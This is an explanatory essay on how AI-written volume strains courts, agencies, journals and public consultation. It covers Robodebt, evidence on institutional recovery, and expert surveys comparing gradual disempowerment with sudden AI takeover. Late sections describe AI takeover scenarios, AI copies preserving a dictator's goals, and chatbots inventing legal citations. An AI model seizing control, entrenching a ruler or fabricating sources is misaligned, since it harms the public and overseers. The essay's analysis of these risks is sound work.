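With AI, someone who hardly cares about a local bus service can send officials a page of orderly argument after a minute's work, and nothing in it has to be false. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues imagine a comment system that checks everyone's identity, so that nobody can write under an invented name. Officials would still misjudge public feeling, because they have learned to treat fluent writing and volume as signs of commitment.

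People also have a reason to send more than one letter. Suppose that 100 residents write to an office that can read 100 letters. If each sends one, the office reads them all. A resident who sends ten while the others send one can expect to have about nine read. If everyone sends ten, the office still reads an average of one letter per resident and leaves 900 unread. Anyone who then sends only one has little chance of having it read.

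People were flooding public agencies with requests before chatbots could write them. After the 2020 American election, activists coordinated so many public records requests that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to take staff away from running elections to look for documents.

### One office and 10,000 comments

Suppose that an office can read 1,000 comments a month and receives 10,000. All of them are honest, but only 1,000 are urgent, because they report a danger that officials do not know about. Of these, 200 come from people who write in poor or unusual English. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

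| What the office does | Urgent comments that staff read | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 1,000 at random | About 100 | Anyone who knows something that nobody else has reported |
| Charges a fee that cuts the total to 1,000 | 500, if half of the urgent writers cannot pay | People with little money |
| Lets AI choose the 1,000 that look most urgent | 740, if it recognises 80% of urgent comments in standard English and 50% of the others | People who write in poor or unusual English |

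Random sampling gives staff a good idea of what commenters think overall, but it favours whoever sends the most. A fee would stop many tenants but hardly affect a property company. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect overloaded offices to add such barriers, including complicated forms and paid fast lanes. In the extreme, an office might stop answering whole classes of request.

In this example, AI triage finds the most urgent comments. But its mistakes affect the same people every month, and writers will learn what gets a comment ranked highly. Once everybody asks a chatbot to make their comment sound urgent, the ranking will be much less useful. The office could reserve 100 of its 1,000 reading slots for a random sample of the rejected comments, so that staff would at least find out what the system was missing.

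### Checking content and auditing decisions

When AI floods public channels with claims, people run short of time to check them. If AI can write a false report in a minute and a journalist needs an hour to check it, one person using AI can keep 60 journalists busy. The journalists must also find the different versions of the story, trace its source and get a correction to readers through the same crowded channels in time to matter.

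Even an unconvincing fake can use up officials' time. In March 2022, a crude fake video appeared to show President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. People quickly exposed it, but the government still had to spend time refuting it in the first weeks of the invasion. Preparation helps. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Taiwanese agencies followed a policy of "humor over rumor" and put out accurate, shareable replies within minutes of spotting a hoax.

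Unauditable authority makes it hard to find out why an institution made a decision, whether a citizen is challenging a government or a regulator is investigating a company. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe three obstacles. First, an AI system's explanation may not match how it reached the decision, and nobody can cross-examine the system under oath. Second, there may be too many decisions to review. If a system decides a million cases a year and wrongs 200 people who share an unusual circumstance, a random audit of 1,000 cases has about an 18 per cent chance of including any of them. Third, trade secrets and contracts can prevent auditors from examining the system at all.

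One advantage of software over an official is that auditors can change a single fact in a case and run it again. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want public bodies to keep detailed records of each AI-assisted decision so that auditors can run such tests.

They also consider two opposing views. One is that societies will adapt without a plan, as they did to the printing press and the internet. They reply that societies may now have years to adapt instead of decades, and that AI could weaken the organisations they would rely on to do it. The other view is that better-behaved AI will solve the problem. They agree that it would help, for example if models flattered people less or refused to impersonate politicians. But even a perfectly behaved model makes it easy to send an office more honest letters than it can handle.

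The argument about congestion seems right. The answer on adaptation is a prediction, but several institutions have already dealt with a surge in volume, so there is some evidence to compare it with.

### More lawsuits for the same judges

The best figures come from American courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since 2005, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share in which somebody appeared without a lawyer stayed close to 11 per cent for most of that time, then rose steeply.

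| | Before AI | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a self-represented party, per year | 23,210 | 41,490 (2025) |
| Share of all civil cases | 11% | 16.8% (2025) |
| Entries in the court record per self-represented case, first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 (mid-2025) |
| The same for cases with lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 (mid-2025) |
| Sampled complaints containing AI-written text | 0.1% | 18% (early 2026) |

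Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs rather than defendants. It was concentrated in areas where a fairly standard document can start a case, such as civil rights and consumer credit, while patent cases hardly changed. Because there were more cases and each generated more paperwork, self-represented cases produced 158 per cent more entries per court than before.

The number of judges barely changes, because only Congress can create new posts, and official guidance prohibits federal judges from drafting opinions with AI. Even so, the cases took no longer than before, and outcomes were similar. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 63 per cent, compared with 60 per cent earlier, and outright wins stayed below 1 per cent. But settlements rose from around 390 to over 900 a quarter, so more people probably got something by going to court.

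The federal courts have absorbed about three years of growth without shutting anyone out and with few changes to how they work. These figures don't show whether judges now give each case less thought. Shah and Levy doubt that this can continue. They suggest letting judges use AI, sending simple cases to magistrate judges, or creating a new lower court in which AI does most of the sorting. Such a court would have the same weakness as AI triage in the office with 10,000 comments.

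Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase, because everyone gained access to chatbots at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Their measure of AI-written text may also be unreliable. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that detectors wrongly flag non-native English speakers more often than others, and that paraphrasing can hide AI text. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged from 10 to 98 per cent of the same set of complaints, depending on its settings.

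The Stanford researchers dealt with this by calibrating their detectors on filings that cited invented cases, which were almost certainly written with AI. They still found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County in California. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* gives a similar figure for Santa Clara and San Francisco combined, excluding debt collection cases.

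State courts handle over 90 per cent of American cases, so a surge in filings there would matter more than one in federal courts. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that state civil cases rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, but court researchers did not know whether AI was responsible. AI can hardly explain much of that rise, since Shah and Levy found AI-written text in only 1 per cent of the federal complaints from 2023.

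### Invented court cases

Fake citations burden courts on a small scale. A chatbot can invent a precedent in a second, and then a judge or an opposing lawyer has to look for it. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers whose brief relied on cases that ChatGPT had made up. By November 2026 Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had collected 2,334 cases with invented material from around the world (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involved people representing themselves, but more than 800 involved lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A separate British count reached 100 in October, including suspected cases (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

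The problem now seems to be shrinking. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter, although some cases will come to light later. The decline was hard to predict. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that Charlotin was still saying in April that the rate was increasing.

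Charlotin gives most of the credit to better AI models. Judges have also raised the penalties, and one lawyer in Oregon had to pay $109,700. Formal rules have been slower to arrive. Denning's *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts* found no statewide court rule on AI in North Carolina and only one trial court district there with an order of its own.

Checking citations has become easier too. The Free Law Project, a non-profit, offers a free tool that compares them with more than 18 million real ones. The tool can confirm that a case exists, but Hicks says it still takes a careful reader to tell whether the case supports the argument. Misused real cases may be replacing fake ones, and Charlotin's falling count would be a poor measure of them.

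The count took about three years to start falling, and AI companies probably contributed more to the decline than the courts did. Charlotin does not consider invented citations a major problem, and 2,334 is tiny compared with the millions of cases courts hear every year.

### Journals and conferences

Unlike courts, editors can stop taking submissions when they receive too many. In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received five times its usual number of stories, many of them written by AI, and closed submissions. It reopened them within about a month. Its editor, Neil Clarke, rejected a submission fee because it would keep out genuine writers who could not afford it.

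Academic outlets have tried several kinds of barrier:

- SocArXiv, a website for social science papers, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 while a committee wrote a policy, as its director Cohen (2026) explains. During that time, good papers on the subject had to go elsewhere too.
- The preprint site arXiv now wants proof that a journal or conference has accepted a computer science review article before it will post it, The Decoder reports. This spares arXiv's volunteers but passes the reading on to someone else.
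- NeurIPS (2026), a machine-learning conference, used a detector that flagged 273 of 969 position papers as largely written by AI. The authors must supply a record of how they used AI, which may be hard for an honest author who kept no drafts.
- ICLR, another machine-learning conference, allows established authors 20 papers each and newcomers one. A new researcher with two good papers therefore has to hold one back.

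STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* notes that two similar conferences had just grown by 50 and 66 per cent in a year, and that ICLR had gone from 20,000 submissions to 60,000. The committee therefore changed the rules before STOC's own submissions rose. It expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers for 2027, or perhaps many more without new limits. The public list of STOC submissions has 1,665 papers, about 17 for each of the 99 committee members, up from 8.

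The committee is less concerned about fraud than about papers that may be correct but whose authors cannot answer questions about them, since AI can now help someone solve an important open problem without understanding it. Each person may now submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and everyone may use AI but must disclose it. Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work.

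The video restores some of the effort that AI removed, because authors still need time to understand a proof well enough to explain it. It adds little to the committee's work, since reviewers do not have to watch. But STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, which puts nervous speakers at a disadvantage. The video also removes the anonymity that protects little-known authors. STOC will consider exceptions for authors who ask.

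STOC adapted within a year, faster than any court, though the number of papers still doubled. The committee calls the new rules experiments, and authors will not hear its decisions until February 2027. Reading capacity may also grow, because AI can improve the speed and quality of reviewing, as Feige (2026) points out in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*. That would help a conference more than a court whose judges are not allowed to use AI to draft opinions.

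### Comments to regulators and ballot initiatives

American agencies invite the public to comment on proposed rules and must respond to the significant points raised. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. In 2021, long after the commission had voted, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. One college student had sent 7.7 million of them under invented names. The finding came too late to help the people whose real comments had been buried among the fakes.

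Those fakes used simple software. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a health care proposal from Idaho, more than half of all the comments received. Volunteers could not tell them from comments by people. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew them.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of AI-written comments since then, perhaps because of the problems with detectors. An agency can answer a million identical letters with one reply, but if AI gives each letter a slightly different argument, the agency has to work out which arguments are new.

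Ballot initiatives let citizens put a proposed law to a popular vote, but organisers have always had to work to draft the text and collect signatures. Altman (2026) argues in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* that AI will make initiatives easier and more frequent by helping organisers draft proposals, find supporters and persuade people. Altman values initiatives as "safety valves" for public anger but fears that faster initiatives will leave no time for debate. In the article's main hypothetical example, an AI-run campaign for mass deportation wins 58 per cent of the vote in a European country in 2029.

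That campaign is fictional, and nobody appears to have counted the real initiatives drafted with AI. The signature requirement also still screens out some initiatives, since each signature must come from a real voter. Altman proposes watermarks on AI content, public-interest AI platforms and independent audits. A state that wanted fewer initiatives could instead require more signatures, but that would favour groups with money to pay collectors.

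### Robodebt and the opposite danger

An institution under pressure may automate its own decisions, as Australia's welfare agency did with Robodebt, a scheme to find people who had received too much in benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave annual income. From 2015 the agency divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

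Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost the job and claimed benefits from January to June. The calculation assigned this person an income of A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 without pay, and the agency then demanded repayment.

Robodebt's automation was simple enough for anyone to check, but the way the agency used it made debts hard to challenge. Staff had previously checked possible debts themselves, often by asking employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Because each review now took staff so little work, the agency went from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

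Australian government lawyers advised in 2014 that using averaged income to calculate welfare debts would be unlawful, and a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled against the practice in 2017. The government did not appeal, but it kept sending debt letters to other people. Deanna Amato, with help from a legal aid office in Victoria, then took her case to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averages alone. The following year it agreed to refund about A$720 million.

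Correction therefore took more than four years and had to come from outside the agency. Meanwhile, people who had lost their payslips or could not face an appeal often paid money they did not owe. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose requiring public bodies to add safeguards as they give AI more to do. For example, a court that moved from using AI for research memos to using it for bail recommendations would have to tell the people affected, keep full records and have a human approve each decision. Human approval might have exposed the flaw in Robodebt sooner, but senior officials had ignored their own lawyers and might have ignored their staff too.

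Robodebt also suggests that a higher volume of appeals isn't always bad. A good chatbot in 2016 could have helped thousands of welfare recipients write appeals. These would have congested the tribunal, but most would have deserved to succeed.

### Redesigning how people take part

Some consultation methods depend much less on how much people write. On a structured deliberation platform, participants vote on one another's short statements. Software then groups people who vote alike and highlights the statements with support in every group.

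Suppose 900 participants form one group and 100 form another. Statement A has the support of 95 per cent of the large group and 10 per cent of the small one, while statement B has the support of 70 per cent of each. A would win a simple count by 865 votes to 700, but the platform would highlight B. Adding 1,000 fake supporters of A to the large group would not change this, because the small group would still reject A. But 100 fakes who passed as members of the small group would raise its support for A from 10 to 55 per cent. Such platforms therefore need a way to confirm that each participant is a real person, preferably without revealing who they are.

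Citizen panels avoid most of this problem because the organisers choose participants at random, so nobody can get in by applying a thousand times. In 2024, fake advertisements impersonating public figures were spreading on social media in Taiwan. The government brought together 447 randomly chosen citizens in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. The citizens wanted platforms to be liable for such advertisements, and a law along these lines passed with support from several parties. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that impersonation advertisements fell by 94 per cent within a year.

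That is an impressive result, but the liability rule may have contributed more to it than the panel that recommended the rule. One of the paper's co-authors, Audrey Tang, was Taiwan's digital minister when the panel met. A panel includes only people who are selected and accept, so it misses those who are too busy or too distrustful to take part. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues would give standing panels on AI regulation some influence by requiring regulators to follow the panels' recommendations or explain publicly why not.

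Both methods suit questions of general policy. A panel could have advised Australia on how to recover overpaid benefits, but someone would still have had to read Deanna Amato's file to decide whether she owed anything. Courts and benefit offices mostly decide individual cases like hers, so better consultation would remove only a small part of their workload.

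## Do weakened institutions recover?

Australia's government eventually stopped Robodebt and agreed to refund the money. If institutions usually recover like this, AI could damage many of them without causing a permanent catastrophe. The slow route therefore depends heavily on whether repair keeps up with damage, as in the toy model.

Nobody has yet observed a society recovering from large-scale institutional damage caused by AI, so the closest evidence comes from other harms, such as the dismantling of democracy by elected leaders, the collapse of ancient states, earthquakes and COVID-19.

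### Which institutions have lost trust

Viktor Valgarðsson, Will Jennings and colleagues combined 3,377 surveys from 1958 to 2019, in which 5.3 million people in 143 countries said how much they trusted various institutions. They calculated worldwide trends from 89 countries that were democracies for most of the period.

| Institution | Change in the share of people who trust it, 1990–2019 |
|---|---|
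| Parliament | 8.4 points lower |
| Government | 7.3 points lower |
| Legal system | No clear trend |
| Civil service | 5.2 points higher |
| Police | 12.5 points higher |

A different statistical method gives a much larger fall in trust in parliaments, from 52.5 to 34.5 per cent. The size of the decline is therefore uncertain, but each method shows that trust fell. People have lost trust in the politicians who represent them but not, on the whole, in the officials who carry out the law.

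Trust can also recover. In Western Europe and North America, trust in the legal system fell until the 1990s and has risen since. Trust in parliament rose in Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and New Zealand, but dropped sharply in Greece, Spain and Portugal around the 2008 financial crisis.

Jennings says declining trust "isn't inevitable" and that citizens still strongly support democratic ideals (University of Southampton, 2025). Valgarðsson, in *Can political trust be rebuilt?*, is more cautious. He thinks trust is easy to break and slow to rebuild, though more equal societies and randomly selected citizen assemblies might help.

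High trust does not always mean an institution works well. In Eastern Europe and Central Asia, trust in parliament rose only in countries that were not democracies, such as Belarus and Russia. People there may have been afraid to answer honestly, or may have heard little criticism of their parliament. The surveys end in 2019, so they contain no information about chatbots.

### How often democracies recover

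Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate how democratic each country is. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses these ratings to track 202 countries and territories. In 2025, 44 countries were becoming less democratic and 18 were becoming more democratic, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005.

Of the 44 countries in decline, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those have since become autocracies. Eight of the other 13 joined the list only in the past two years, so their decline may still be at an early stage. The most common method is media censorship, which has worsened in 32 of the 44 countries, followed by repression of civil society groups in 30. Reporters and campaigners are often the people who expose abuses, so this kind of decline can make abuses harder to correct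 early on.

Recovery is common. The V-Dem Institute's *U-turns* (2025) examined 99 declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. In about 80 per cent of them, the country became an autocracy. But in 46 per cent of the 99 cases, the country later returned to democracy. In those cases, the decline usually lasted only about five years before it reversed.

Democratic declines that lasted more than ten years almost never ended in recovery, with Bolivia the only possible exception. This may be because autocrats become harder to remove as they fill the courts and police with loyalists, or because countries with weak oppositions decline for longer. Democracy can still return much later, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1989, 41 years after the communists took power.

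*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) reports even more encouraging figures. Since 1900, 48 per cent of all declines in democracy have turned around, rising to 70 per cent in the past 30 years. In 93 per cent of these turnarounds, the country regained or exceeded its earlier level of democracy. However, these figures include dictatorships that became harsher for a while and then returned to normal.

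Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr point out in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025) that more than half of the U-turns between 1900 and 2022 began and ended without democracy. Among countries that did return to democracy, they found that 82 per cent of recoveries before 1994 lasted at least five years. Of the 21 recoveries since then, only those in Mali and Malawi lasted that long, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

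Five of those 21 recoveries ended in 2022, the last year of data, so it was too early to judge them. Without them, the count is two out of 16. The test is also quite strict, because a country fails it if its score falls by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, even if it remains a democracy.

Both sets of findings can be true. Suppose that 100 democracies begin to decline and do as well as those since 1994. About 84 become autocracies, and about 45 of these regain democracy. If one recovery in eight lasts, only about six of the 45 will hold their gains for five years. (This is a rough calculation, since the two studies define recovery differently.)

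Bianchi and colleagues give three reasons why recoveries fail:

- *The old rulers leave allies and laws behind.* After Poland's Law and Justice party lost power in 2023, a court it had filled with sympathisers and a president allied with it blocked reforms.
- *The new rulers like the powers they inherit.* Zambia's president Hakainde Hichilema promised more democracy when he won in 2021, but his government has since restricted the opposition.
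- *Outside help has declined.* Western governments spend less on supporting democracy abroad, while China, Russia and others offer money without asking for free elections.

Officials loyal to the old government can delay reformers for years if the reformers follow every legal procedure. But if reformers break the rules to remove those officials, they weaken the rule of law they want to restore.

### A test in Hungary

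Hungary will show whether a country can recover after a much longer decline. Between 2009 and 2025 it lost 0.45 points on V-Dem's scale from 0 to 1, more than any other country now in decline. In April 2026, after 16 years of Viktor Orbán's rule, voters gave Péter Magyar's new party more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament.

In *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, Carothers (2026) judges the government's first four months mostly a success. It closed an office that Orbán's party had used to intimidate independent organisations, and created an agency to recover stolen public assets. Recovering them will be slow, partly because the old government made much of its corruption legal. In *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, Scheppele (2026) thinks undoing the damage is harder than winning the election.

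Magyar's majority lets him change the constitution, which Poland's reformers could not do. It also leaves the opposition with little power to stop him if he decides to keep some of Orbán's powers.

### What the democracy figures can tell us about AI

Some researchers doubt that democracy is declining worldwide. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade in indicators that depend less on expert opinion, such as how often ruling parties lose elections. Constant bad news might have made experts too pessimistic, but V-Dem researchers tested for such a bias and found none. They also point out that "objective" indicators require judgement too. The dispute matters more for worldwide totals than for well-documented cases like Hungary.

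A bigger problem is that none of these declines was mainly due to AI. In most recent cases, elected leaders deliberately dismantled the checks on their power, and recovery often began when voters removed them, as in Brazil in 2022 and Poland in 2023. If trust fell because millions of people had changed how they get information and settle disputes, there would be no single leader to vote out, but fewer people might be determined to block a recovery.

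### What past collapses were like

Much older evidence suggests that people can become better at recovering. Riris and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, studied how prehistoric populations shrank and recovered over 30,000 years. Archaeologists estimate such changes from radiocarbon dates, because larger populations generally leave more charcoal, bones and other remains. According to Bournemouth University (2024), the disturbances included volcanic eruptions, wars, droughts and colonialism.

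In data from 16 locations around the world, populations that suffered frequent downturns became better at withstanding and recovering from later ones. Farming and herding societies were more likely to suffer a crisis but were also more resilient overall (*Historical data suggest hard knocks to human societies build long-term resilience*, 2024).

Survivors may have learned to store food, move animals or cooperate with their neighbours. If societies can learn from AI harms in the same way, a series of small incidents could leave them better prepared. But a gradual loss of trust is harder to notice than a drought. The study also tracked population rather than institutions, and a population can recover even if its courts, laws and rulers never return.

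States have often fared worse than populations. Peter Turchin and colleagues on the historical database Seshat have collected cases of societies in severe political crisis, and Turchin's *End Times* (2023) reports results from about 100 of them. Three-quarters ended in revolution, civil war or both, and in one-fifth civil wars recurred for a century or more. In 60 per cent, the state ended because it was conquered or broke apart.

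A minority of societies got through their crises with much less bloodshed. Britain faced mass protests in the 1830s and 1840s but avoided revolution, partly by extending the vote and repealing the tariffs that kept bread expensive. Russia's rulers abolished serfdom in 1861 after losing the Crimean War. That reform helped postpone revolution but did not prevent it in 1917. In both countries, part of the elite gave up some of its advantages. Doing the same may be the hardest step for those who control a profitable new technology.

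Seshat's crisis cases cannot show how often societies avoid a crisis, because researchers chose societies that had one. The percentages also depend on what historians count as a crisis and when they think it ended.

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, surveyed more than 400 societies for *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He argues that many early states relied on dominating and taxing their people, and that growing inequality made them fragile. When such a state collapsed, ordinary people were sometimes better off. After the fall of the western Roman Empire, people in some regions grew taller, a sign of better nutrition.

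Kemp does not find this reassuring about the future. When ancient states collapsed, people could usually still farm, herd or forage, whereas most people today depend on distant suppliers for food and power. Some modern states also have nuclear weapons. Because the world economy is so interconnected, he expects a future collapse to be global, leaving no unaffected region to help the rest.

### How people behave under stress

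Sociologists who have studied earthquakes, floods and explosions since the 1950s have mostly found that people help each other when order breaks down, rather than turning on each other as collapse scenarios often assume. Mass panic is rare, and neighbours often do much of the rescue work before professionals arrive.

Such cooperation depends partly on relationships that people formed earlier. The political scientist Daniel Aldrich contrasts two districts of Kobe, Japan, where fires spread after the 1995 earthquake. In Mano, residents who had campaigned together for decades organised bucket brigades to fight the fires. In Mikura, where ties were weaker, people watched their homes burn. If AI companions and assistants left people with fewer such ties, the effect might become obvious only in an emergency.

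Experiments after disasters give mixed results. Several years after the 2004 tsunami, people in Thai villages that were hit were more trusting than people in similar villages that were not. After Chile's 2010 earthquake, villagers in the affected area trusted others as much as people elsewhere did, but returned less money to those who had trusted them.

Disasters with someone to blame can divide people for much longer. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the lawsuits lasted nearly 20 years. Sociologists who studied the fishing town of Cordova found lasting stress and distrust, and called the town a "corrosive community". Damage from AI would probably resemble the oil spill more than an earthquake, because it would come from identifiable companies and people would disagree about how bad it was.

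Countries where people had more trust in government and in one another had fewer COVID-19 infections, according to a study in *The Lancet* of 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021 (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022). Official ratings of how well countries had prepared for a pandemic did not predict infection rates. If the relationship between trust and infections is causal, raising trust in government everywhere to Denmark's level would have reduced infections by about 13 per cent, and raising people's trust in one another to Denmark's level would have reduced them by about 40 per cent.

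The link between trust and infections may not be causal, since trusting countries differ from others in many ways and the researchers had to estimate infections where testing was poor. Still, the result suggests a risk on the slow route, because AI might weaken trust between people even if confidence in the police and civil service holds up. It also shows that the damage has limits, since countries with low trust had more infections but their societies did not collapse.

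### Could a collapse be permanent?

A worldwide collapse would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovered. In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered disasters that killed 50, 90 or 99.99 per cent of people. The worst would leave about 800,000 survivors. She thought even this would probably not lead to extinction, because the survivors would live in many separate groups and could use the food and tools left behind.

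In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that survivors of a catastrophe would probably rebuild civilization. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, and survivors would begin with crops and animals that took earlier farmers thousands of years to breed. They could also learn from books and abandoned machines, so they wouldn't have to rediscover everything.

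Industry is a harder case, since the Industrial Revolution happened only once and relied on coal. People have already burned much of the coal that was easiest to reach. MacAskill thinks enough remains to industrialize again, but sees the possible need for it as an extra reason to leave it in the ground. Ord is also fairly optimistic, and notes that city ruins would provide metal in a more convenient form than ore.

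Having many groups of survivors improves the odds of recovery. If 50 groups each had only a 5 per cent chance of rebuilding an industrial civilisation, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92 per cent. But the chances would not be fully independent, because a ruined climate or a shortage of accessible fuel would hold back every group at once.

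These arguments apply even more strongly to institutional decline alone, which would kill far fewer people than Rodriguez's worst disaster and leave most factories and libraries standing. Only a much deadlier disaster, or something that prevented rebuilding, would probably make the collapse permanent.

### Why a dictatorship might last

A dictatorship could be an obstacle to recovery. In a 2008 essay, the economist Bryan Caplan asked why totalitarian regimes had not lasted longer. One reason he gave was succession. The leaders who followed Stalin and Mao were less ruthless, and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms helped end the Soviet Union. Another was that comparison with freer and richer countries made both citizens and rulers doubt the system.

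A totalitarian world government would have no freer neighbours. Caplan guessed there was a 5 per cent chance that such a government would arise within the next thousand years and last a thousand years or more.

Advanced AI could also help solve the succession problem. MacAskill suggests that a ruler could build AI systems that share the ruler's goals and keep copies of them. If a system's goals later began to change, another system could compare it with the original copy and correct it. This could preserve the ruler's wishes more exactly than human heirs can.

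Together with the automated police and surveillance that Kulveit and colleagues describe, such copies make permanent dictatorship more plausible than permanent ruin. Regimes rarely make U-turns after more than a decade of decline, which gives the argument some support, though those regimes did not have advanced AI. But one regime would first have to defeat or absorb all the others. At the end of 2025 the world had 92 autocracies, many of them rivals, and 87 democracies. The AI systems would also have to remain loyal for centuries, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

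### What may be different about AI

There are three arguments that damage from AI would be harder to repair than damage from earlier shocks. None can be tested against history, because no past shock combined the features they depend on.

AI could change society too quickly for institutions to respond. Countries that reversed a democratic decline typically did so within four to six years, about as long as one electoral cycle. If AI changed work, news and government substantially every year, voters and judges might still be dealing with one problem when the next arrived. However, institutions may adopt AI slowly enough to adjust, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

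*Reach* matters because recovery often relies on outside help. Trams were running again in Hiroshima three days after the atomic bomb, and the rest of Japan could still send people and supplies. Western Europe rebuilt after the Second World War with American money. If the same few AI systems weakened institutions in every country at once, there might be nobody able to help.

But AI would probably not harm all countries equally. The 2008 financial crisis was global, yet trust in parliament rose in Denmark and fell in Greece. The countries that coped better with AI could offer the others aid and an example to follow.

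The most serious argument that weakened institutions may not recover is that AI could damage the press, the courts and the trust between people, all of which a society needs in order to find out what is wrong and fix it. An earthquake, by contrast, destroys bridges but does not stop people from agreeing that the bridges are gone. The closest precedent for damage to these means of repair is an autocrat who censors the media and takes over the courts, and many countries have recovered from that, at least for a while.

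Unlike an earthquake, AI could also help repair the damage it does to institutions. For example, it could help a court clear its backlog or a reporter search a million leaked documents.

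## How the slow and sudden routes compare and affect each other

Weakened institutions often take years to recover, and a sudden danger could arrive before they do. Ranking the two routes therefore requires considering both how likely each is alone and how much each increases the risk from the other.

### What surveys and forecasts ask

Hardly any surveys ask experts to compare the routes, and personal estimates usually combine them. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction from AI by any route within a decade at above 10 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety. Geoffrey Hinton has said 10 to 20 per cent, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him saying that anybody who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess".

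A large 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", combining both outcomes in one question. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Someone who feared a takeover next year could have given the same answer as someone who feared gradual disempowerment over a century.

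The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, from February 2026, has the same problem. The median estimate among its 59 respondents was a 25 per cent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. One respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. All the respondents were attending a summit on existential risk, so they were unlikely to think the danger was small.

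Of the 59 people, 43 also wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the group wanted slightly less work on the risk of AI systems taking over by themselves. These preferences partly reflect which problem they consider neglected, so they do not show that the group thinks a human takeover is more likely.

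Forecasts with precise definitions tend to leave the slow route out. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. That would be about 800 million deaths. The median expert answered separately for a world where AI improves slowly and one where it improves fast:

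| Chance of such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves slowly | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI improves rapidly | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Gradual disempowerment could happen in full without counting here, because it doesn't require anyone to die. The same experts gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that, if AI improves rapidly, two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. That outcome is closer to the slow route, but far from a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

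*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. For each of five kinds, the experts saw a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within five years, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. Two of the five, dangerous capabilities and weapons or cyberattacks, seem mostly to involve sudden events. The other three, concentrated power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm, usually build up slowly. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so these figures are of little use for estimating existential risk.

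The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which predates ChatGPT, is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two routes. In it, 75 researchers assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and "other". In one scenario, a single hostile system quickly takes over the world. In another, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure and people gradually lose the ability to steer. The median for each of the five was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, so respondents did not clearly rate either the sudden or the gradual route as more likely. "Other" got 20 per cent, and respondents' typical confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

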